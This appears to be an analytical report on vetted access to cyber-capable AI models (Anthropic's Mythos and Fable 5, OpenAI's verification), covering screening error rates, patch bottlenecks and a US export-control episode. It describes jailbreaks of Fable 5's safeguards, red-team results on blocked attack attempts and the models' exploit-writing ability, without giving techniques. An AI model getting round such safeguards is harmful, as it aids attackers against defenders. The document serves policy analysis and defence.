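Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic requires members to let it store their data, with some exemptions, and staff review automated safety alerts by default. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies.

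The company also offers some customers the results of a restricted model without letting them prompt it. Since August, for example, large customers have been able to get a Mythos 5 scan of their code, which returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), an attacker has much less opportunity to steer a model that returns only a patch or an alert. This is a good way to reach organizations without security experts, such as some water utilities. The dual-use problem remains, because a list of flaws in somebody else's code would still help an attacker, so it matters that customers scan only code they own.

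### How many attackers and defenders a check lets through

Neither company appears to have published the error rates of its checks, but an example with invented numbers can illustrate how strictness affects them. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are attackers. A lenient check refuses 90% of the attackers and 5% of the honest applicants, while a strict check refuses 99% of the attackers and 20% of the honest applicants.

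| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers admitted | 10 | 1 |
| Honest applicants refused | 495 | 1,980 |
| Honest share of all refusals | 85% | 95% |

In both cases, most of the people refused are honest, because honest applicants outnumber attackers 99 to 1. If only ten of the 10,000 applicants were attackers, the lenient check would admit one of them and refuse about 500 honest people, who would make up 98% of refusals. A refusal therefore isn't good evidence that somebody is dangerous.

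The strict check keeps out nine more attackers than the lenient one but turns away 1,485 more honest applicants, or 165 for each additional attacker. That is worthwhile only if one attacker with access would do more harm than 165 defenders would prevent, which seems unlikely for help with malware analysis but quite possible for a model that can attack a power grid. With tiers, a company can apply the strict check only to the dangerous capability. If 200 honest applicants need that capability, the strict check wrongly refuses 40 of them, and applicants who don't need it can go through the lenient check.

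Letting people reapply also has a large effect. If every refused applicant tried the lenient check once more and its errors were independent between attempts, the number of honest people refused would fall from 495 to about 25, while the number of attackers admitted would rise from 10 to 19. In practice the errors are probably not independent, because a person without an acceptable identity document will fail both times and an attacker may return with a better forgery.

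Screening applicants doesn't stop attackers from acquiring approved accounts later. The lenient check approves 9,405 honest applicants. If one in 500 of them loses control of an account in a year, attackers will gain about 19 accounts, nearly twice as many as they obtained by lying. This risk justifies OpenAI's requirement that users have physical security keys.

The companies could measure part of their error rate by hiring people to apply under false pretences. If 300 such applications all failed, a company could be 95% confident that it admits fewer than 1% of similar impostors. Real attackers might be better at deceiving the company, so passing the test would be a minimum standard.

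### What the companies have published

Anthropic tested its access tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-step attacks. The public model's safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Under Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

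The results show that the tiers work as Anthropic intended and rely heavily on vetting. A dishonest Red Team member would meet little resistance to an ordinary break-in, although Anthropic still blocks actions such as deploying ransomware. The Defense result comes from only 50 attempts, so the true share that gets past the blocks could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. If the share is 8%, somebody who made 20 independent attempts would have an 81% chance of getting at least one past the blocks. That person might still fail to complete the attack, and 18 or 19 blocked attempts should attract a reviewer's attention.

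These tests measure how well the safeguards stop attacks, but not how often the safeguards interrupt defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still be blocked by mistake, and OpenAI gives similar warnings, but neither company appears to have published how often this happens.

There is also little evidence of defensive results. In April OpenAI reported that Codex Security had helped repair more than 3,000 serious flaws, but that product is separate and works by scanning code and proposing repairs, so the figure does not measure what verified access achieved. In May OpenAI wrote that early users of GPT-5.5-Cyber had confirmed serious flaws in critical systems, and promised a technical account later. Anthropic's large published counts of flaws come from Glasswing partners and its own scanning, not from the hundreds or thousands of ordinary security teams that a verification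 programme should help.

Neither company appears to publish how many people have applied, how many it has refused, where they live or how long they waited. There are also no public counts of approved users caught carrying out attacks, or of approved accounts that were stolen. There may have been very little abuse, or the companies may have missed it or prefer not to discuss it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of fraud checks would help fraudulent applicants pass them. But publishing totals for each tier would give attackers little help, and regulators could use them to judge whether a scheme keeps out enough attackers to justify excluding some defenders.

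### Objections to private verification

Verification lets private companies decide who can use a defensive technology. OpenAI says it wants to automate these decisions using clear, objective criteria. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", Fouad Matin, a security researcher at the company, told reporters in April, according to Axios. The current rules only partly meet that goal, because an identity document is an objective criterion but an applicant's ability to strengthen the security ecosystem is a matter of judgement. A refused individual may also never learn why.

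Anthropic is more open than OpenAI about using judgement. In October it listed grounds on which it might refuse an organisation, including the legal environment where the organisation operates and the risk that somebody could compel it to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but an applicant can do little about its country's laws. Applicants to either company can try again, which helps much more after a clerical mistake than after a disagreement about policy. An independent body that heard appeals in confidence would be better.

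Stored prompts create a privacy risk beyond that of identity documents. A security team's prompts can contain a client's secret code or details of an unrepaired flaw, which would be valuable to a thief. But monitoring is difficult without these records, especially when an attack consists of many innocent-looking requests. Anthropic's answer is to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control, though this option was not yet available when it introduced the three tiers in October. It would help large customers most. Researchers who publish under pseudonyms because they fear lawsuits or their own governments would still have to identify themselves.

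The early membership supports the complaint that verification favours large firms. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* that OpenAI's first named participants included Bank of America, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. The list also included smaller security companies, and OpenAI gave its first grants to specialists such as Trail of Bits and Semgrep. Admitting large organisations early makes sense because many people depend on their systems, but these organisations also already have the lawyers, certificates and security staff that make applying easy.

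Both companies have responded with money and free services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services in the United States and abroad. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. In October, it began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, so maintainers can get help without becoming experts in using a restricted model (Anthropic, 2026).

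Subsidies do more to lower the price of access than to widen eligibility. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, so a discount does not help a hospital in an excluded country. Even where access is available, Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence for Red Team Access emphasises certificates and accreditations that are easier to get in places with a large security industry. Defense Access has looser requirements, and hospitals and town utilities can apply for it. A breakdown of approvals by country and size of organisation would show whether they are getting access.

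Approved accounts are also worth stealing or renting out. OpenAI forbids resale and access on behalf of outside customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a security firm offers to clients. It also requires Red Team members to use company-controlled devices and carry out background checks. These rules make theft harder, but a physical key cannot stop its owner from running an attack for a friend. Only monitoring or a later investigation would catch that misuse, and investigators could then at least use the verified identity to work out whom to question.

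## Claude Mythos Preview: a model given only to selected defenders

Security teams could apply to join the verification programmes, but Anthropic itself chose most of the organisations that got Claude Mythos Preview. From 7 April until early June 2026, only about 50 organisations were allowed to use it. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate scheme, and almost everyone else had to wait.

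### Why Anthropic withheld the model

To attack a program, someone has to find a flaw in it and then write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models write exploits for flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight, and by morning it had written a complete exploit.

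The Firefox result was narrow because almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already patched. Without them, Mythos Preview took full control in fewer than 5% of attempts. Anthropic's broader test of its models, on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, is more convincing. Mythos Preview completely hijacked ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 hijacked none.

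Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers would probably get it too as their models improved. In June, Anthropic expected many of them to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Carlini and colleagues compare the arrival of models like Mythos Preview with that of fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs to software until something crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The researchers expect the same of AI in the long run, but they thought attackers might gain more in the short run, especially if developers released such models carelessly. This supports delaying public release rather than restricting access permanently. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block dangerous requests.

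### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic began with organisations whose software many others depend on. It promised them and other participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

On 2 June Anthropic announced an expansion that would add about 150 organisations to its roughly 50 existing partners, for a total of about 200 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Some news reports gave the figure as 150, which counts only the new organisations, and others as 200, which includes the existing partners. The total was still a plan on that day, because each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

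The new organisations were based in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Choosing partners by their reach favoured organisations that mostly had good security teams already, and OpenAI's early admissions did the same. A town's water utility would never qualify by reach, but it might benefit if the company that wrote its control software qualified.

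### From 23,019 possible flaws to 75 patches

While its partners examined their own code, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Separate copies then each searched a file for a flaw and ran the program to confirm it, and another copy judged whether the result was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD produced several dozen findings for less than $20,000, or a few hundred dollars each.

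People at Anthropic or outside security firms then reproduced flaws, reassessed their severity, checked whether fixes already existed and wrote reports for the maintainers. Anthropic published these figures on 22 May.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 23,019 | Possible flaws of every severity |
| 6,202 | Possible flaws that the model rated high or critical |
| 1,752 | Flaws from the 6,202 that people had checked |
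| 1,587 | Checked flaws that were real (90.6%) |
| 1,094 | Checked flaws that people confirmed as high or critical (62.4%) |
| 530 | High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers |
| 75 | Flaws from the 530 that maintainers had patched |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. They had fixed only 0.3% of all the flaws, but that figure is misleading because it includes flaws they had never heard of. Nobody had yet checked 4,450 of the 6,202 that looked serious.

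Some of the 530 reported flaws are also not among the 1,094 in the table. Some maintainers had asked for reports straight away, so Anthropic sent them 1,129 unchecked findings, of which the model rated 175 high or critical. If all 175 are among the 530, people had reviewed only about 355 of the reported flaws. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Adding 355 and 827 gives 1,182, 88 more than the 1,094. Reviewers may have raised the severity of some flaws that the model had rated lower, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

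The 1,752 checked flaws were also not a random sample, because Anthropic's policy was to send the most severe-looking flaws to human reviewers first. The company applied the 62.4% confirmation rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which assumes that the unchecked flaws are as likely to be confirmed as the checked ones. Its earlier projection gives reason for caution. In April, Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from 198 reports, in 89% of which experts had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating. May's 62.4% is not directly comparable, because it also counts false alarms as failures. But even among the flaws that proved real, reviewers confirmed only 69% as high or critical.

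Some news reports mixed up the numbers further. Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, and Anthropic's tally of open-source flaws of every severity listed 97 as patched. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* combines these figures, describing more than 10,000 serious flaws across 1,000 open-source projects, with only 97 patched. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) more accurately calls the open-source findings candidates.

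### Why repairs were slow

Checking reports was one bottleneck. Reviewers had assessed 198 by 7 April and 1,752 by 22 May, or about 35 a day if both figures count the same kind of review. At that pace, checking the remaining 4,450 would have taken until late September, even if the model had found nothing new.

Maintainers were the other constraint. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Across 1,000 projects, 3,900 flaws would average about four each, or eight weeks' work for a team that fixed one at a time. Some projects would have more, and maintainers were already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-written reports from other people.

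ThreatCluster's *Claude Mythos Unleashes Vulnerability Discovery Bottleneck* summarises a Dark Reading article based on analysis by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. By September, Mythos had produced more than 26,000 findings, of which about 10% (roughly 2,600) had been disclosed and less than 1% (fewer than 260) had been patched. The findings include minor and unconfirmed flaws, so these figures exaggerate the danger. But the usual 90 days had passed for everything Anthropic reported before mid-June, so the project's recent start could no longer explain the low number of patches.

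Garrity had been sceptical from the start. In April CSO reported that he could trace only one entry in the public catalogue of software flaws to Glasswing. It was too early to expect many, but in August he was still asking where the flaws were, on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). Some may have been fixed without an announcement. Garrity also found, reassuringly, that the number of flaws attackers exploited was not growing from year to year.

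Publishing a flaw carries risk, because attackers can read the announcement or compare the repaired code with the old version. Mythos Preview could also turn a known flaw into an exploit. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) describes a case from October in which attackers were exploiting a file-sharing program through a critical flaw that researchers had found with a Mythos model. The flaw let an intruder bypass the login and run commands. Defenders who install updates slowly can therefore be worse off for a while after someone finds and reports a flaw.

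### Mozilla's 271 repairs

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had much less trouble with repairs. It tested an early version of Mythos Preview and in April released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws the model had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

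In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called 271 "an extraordinary number" of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's developers don't yet know about.

Mozilla had advantages that most open-source projects lack. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla also controls its own code and sends updates directly to its users, so it didn't have to persuade outside volunteers to act.

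It is hard to say how much of this was due to Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, so the new model seems to have found over ten times as many flaws. But between the two releases Mozilla also built a much better harness, the software that directs a model, lets it run tests and discards findings it cannot reproduce. Mozilla credits both the model and the harness. It had already found serious flaws with Opus 4.6 and advised other developers to start with whatever modern model they could get.

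A high rating also doesn't mean an attacker could have taken over a computer. Firefox confines web pages to a sandbox, a restricted process, and an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to escape it. Mozilla rates flaws by the kind of crash they cause and seldom builds an exploit to check. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports Mozilla's view that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen, though no human team could have found so many so quickly.

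### Did Anthropic need to restrict it?

The best early evidence from outside Anthropic came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI built a simulated company network, where a complete takeover required 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

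The model made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If it is 30%, an attacker who tried five times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But AISI's test network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert somebody. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

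*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence up to June. It combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and estimates that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the existing trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had concluded that the two models were equally good, partly because several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received.

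Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. The public catalogue showed serious flaws at 21 notable organisations running 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered $100 million in credits, so organisations may have found more flaws because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

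AISLE, a company that sells a competing system for finding flaws, made a more direct challenge. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its researcher Stanislav Fort describes showing eight small or cheap models the function containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The models did worse on the OpenBSD flaw, where only one worked out the full chain of reasoning.

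The test was much easier than the original search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models received detailed context and hints about where to look. Fort acknowledges that the experiment did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves. After a reader's question, Fort also showed six models the repaired function. Three reported a flaw every time, and only one never did.

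False alarms matter a lot when a model scans a whole program. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model catches every flaw but also flags 10% of the sound functions. Somebody would then have to check about 100 false alarms for each real flaw. The ability to write exploits makes a model dangerous, but it also saves defenders time. The model can check its own findings by writing an exploit, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised so few false alarms.

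AISLE later built a scanner that searches entire programs rather than hand-picked extracts. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw using equally small models, and that maintainers had confirmed some new flaws it found in FreeBSD. The new flaws are better evidence than the old one because nobody knew about them beforehand.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered AISLE directly. In its May update, it agreed that public models could already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. But its main worry, as Cheng and colleagues explained, was exploit writing. The evidence supports restricting exploit writing much more strongly than it supports restricting the ability to find flaws. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could separate the two, so it withheld both.

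By June, Schneier was less impressed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, said there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic had already said it was withholding them because describing unpatched flaws would put users at risk. The usual practice is to wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before publishing details, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

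On 7 April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some of its unpublished reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document changes the code. When Anthropic publishes one of these reports, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the report already existed in April. The hashes don't show how serious the flaws were or verify the total of 23,019.

Schneier's complaint is partly right, because Anthropic could have published more about its totals without naming any vulnerable program. For example, it could have given the share of each week's reported flaws that maintainers had patched after 30, 60 and 90 days. But Schneier's claim that Mythos was no better at finding flaws went further than the data supported.

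### What regulators learned without public access

Governments reacted to Mythos Preview faster than they had to ChatGPT. Anthropic had warned American officials about the model in March. Within hours of the announcement on 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of financial firms to warn them about it. Several large American banks began testing the model at the officials' urging. A week later, the Treasury was seeking its own access.

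The Bank of Canada also met major lenders that week, and the Bank of England planned to discuss the model with the group that coordinates how British financial firms withstand disruption. India's finance minister met with banks on 23 April. At a meeting hosted by Japan's financial regulator the next day, officials and companies agreed to form a working group. Australia's banking regulator held several meetings and urged banks to be more vigilant. In May, 32 members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the national cyber director about revisiting federal cybersecurity policy.

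This is decent evidence against the idea that regulators need a public release before they will act. It helped that bank supervisors already worried about break-ins, had authority over banks, and could call the heads of the largest ones to a meeting. The officials who had to respond to a chatbot that wrote school essays had none of these advantages.

But none of these meetings appears to have produced a binding rule by early June. Most of the officials also relied on Anthropic's own description of its model. AISI published its evaluation on 13 April, six days after the announcement and after the first American, Canadian and British responses. A company that describes its product as dangerous may be giving an honest warning, but it is also advertising how capable the product is. Officials who cannot test a model cannot easily judge how far to trust such a description.

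AISI is the exception. It learned a lot about what the model could do to a weakly defended network, even though the model was not released to the public. Few other governments had a comparable body with access.

Regulators could also have learned from the partners, but at first the partners were limited in what they could share. Anthropic later allowed them to share their findings more widely, including with regulators and open-source maintainers, as Techzine reported in May. By then the Dutch government had raised concerns about the model's ability to build complete attacks. A supervisor deciding how quickly banks should install patches would have wanted the partners' findings in the first week.

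### Who was left out

European banks were among the most prominent organisations without access. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting the model's release, but the limits kept European banks from running the tests their American competitors were running. By mid-May the French developer Mistral was building a model for banks without access. Anthropic also refused a request for access from a member of a Chinese think tank.

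Organisations without access still benefited from the partners' work. Anyone who updated Firefox got Mozilla's 271 repairs, and a European bank that uses Microsoft's software gets Microsoft's patches. But banks also write a lot of their own software, and no partner was going to search that.

Smaller defenders had the same problem and less money. Brett Goldstein argued in the New York Times that the model put individuals and small teams at a disadvantage. Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Even if the total is only 200,000, Glasswing covered about 0.1% of them after its expansion.

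These defenders could still use weaker models well. AISLE released its scanner for free, and Cisco published a specification for building a system like its own. Anthropic offered qualifying customers the harness it had developed with its partners, for use with public models. All of this helps a team that already has a programmer to spare. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) found in October that many businesses had changed how they find and repair flaws, but that progress was very uneven. Many companies still took weeks or months to install a patch.

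Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, for general access on 9 June, sooner than many people expected. For the nine weeks before that, a defender's access depended mainly on whether Anthropic had thought to include them.

### The breach on launch day

Bloomberg News reported on 21 April that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They did not have a copy of the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

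The breach shows why adding partners is risky, however deserving they are. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in each month. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one breach in a month is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200, it is about 87%. To keep the overall risk at about 39%, Anthropic would have to cut each organisation's monthly risk to about 0.25%. Its security requirements for new partners therefore had to reduce risk substantially just to keep the expansion from making another breach more likely.

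## Government control of release in the United States, June to November 2026

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI wrote its own rules for verified access. In June 2026 the US government began making some of these decisions. It made Anthropic withdraw a model three days after releasing it to the public, and within two weeks it asked OpenAI to hold one back.

### A voluntary review

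On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have reached that level. A developer may then voluntarily give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners with officials.

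The 30-day wait comes before the trusted partners get the model, not before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners then have the model to themselves.

The order rules out using this review to create a mandatory licence. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, secured that limit because he thinks licensing would let the biggest developers capture their regulator, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). TechTarget described the scheme as voluntary on paper but warned that companies with federal contracts might be unofficially required to take part. An earlier draft had reportedly asked for 90 days instead of 30.

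Other parts of the order dealt with problems that Project Glasswing had exposed. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and prioritize repairs. The Department of Homeland Security was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic had mostly missed these small defenders when it chose partners by their reach.

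### One model in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, which has misuse classifiers, went to everyone. Claude Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a copy. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

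In April Anthropic had withheld an entire model because it could not separate the dangerous abilities from the others, but two months later it thought it could. People could use the company's strongest model without vetting for ordinary work such as spreadsheets, and a power company's security team could apply for access to the dangerous abilities. The arrangement depends heavily on the classifiers, because Fable 5 has all the abilities of Mythos 5.

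Anthropic therefore invited outsiders to try to break its safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of attempts in a bug bounty, which pays people for the faults they find, produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards that unlocks a whole range of forbidden behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive, and kept records of all use for 30 days to catch them.

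### The letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a government licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

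Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everybody but kept its other models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It argued that if every developer had to recall models over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

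Commerce had tried to restrict access by nationality, but the restriction affected everyone because Anthropic had sold Fable 5 without asking who its customers were. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should record every customer's nationality in case this happens again, which would make general release less open. Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. Under the letter, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, but a Canadian engineer at Anthropic on a work visa could not have used it to help repair the safeguards.

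Shevlane's main argument for structured access was that the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it, and Anthropic did so worldwide in a few hours. The shutdown also shows that a government can order a developer to withdraw a model. Shevlane had suggested that governments might set the terms of access, but probably had in mind a system similar to alcohol licensing rather than a private letter sent on a Friday evening.

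### Why the administration acted

Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the letter. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Sacks wrote that the government told the company about the jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it minor and refused to fix it. IAPP reports that a senior official told Politico export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who say the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the executive order.

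Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch of Fable 5. A source close to the company told FOX Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. No public record of the calls confirms or refutes these accounts.

Officials were also worried about China. Axios reported that a couple of weeks earlier the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing the threat. That access is a better reason for an export control than the jailbreak was, because it concerns who receives the model. But it supports vetting Mythos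 partners more strictly, and it doesn't explain taking Fable 5 away from the public.

Officials and Anthropic also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the model's full hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

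If that is right, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic was testing its own product and stood to benefit from this result. However, the other models were commercially available, so anyone with Amazon's report could have repeated the comparison, and the government does not appear to have published any evidence against the result.

Many security professionals agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter on 14 June that had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the jailbreak only allowed code review, which they did not consider an offensive skill, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They asked for rules made through a democratic process that give companies time to fix problems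 before the government punishes them (Defense One, 2026).

Two experts pointed out an inconsistency. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the government's order, complained that some signatories were now playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, thought the letter contradicted itself and added that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. The criticism is fair, and it applies partly to Anthropic, which kept Mythos 5 from the public because it was better at exploitation than any other model. The company's position is still coherent because the jailbreak did not unlock those abilities, but describing the underlying model as "not uniquely good" is harder to defend.

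### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods and technology. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly, for example to stop American firms from supplying chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never sent one this broad.

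Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

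Both grounds require an export, and it is doubtful that there was one. A person in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives text, but not the weights or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control. Congress is considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that BIS doesn't already have that power.

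The government's best reply is probably that selling a model's answers may in effect export some of its technology, because a foreign laboratory that collects enough answers can train a copy of the model, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument, by analogy with ordinary software. The rules treat showing source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but they exempt object code, the version that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make selling answers an export. A court might still distinguish the two cases, because Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts at distillation.

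The rule on military intelligence also fits the letter badly. The rule covers a list of countries, while the letter applied to Canadians and Britons as much as to Russians and did not identify any military use.

Four members of Congress from both parties also questioned the procedure in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had gone through the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before it controls an emerging technology, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to for the kind of letter Commerce had sent. He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk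 and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had less reason to decide the question. The order looks legally weak, but that gave Anthropic little protection, because a company with 90 minutes to act and criminal penalties for disobeying will comply before it challenges the order.

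### How access returned

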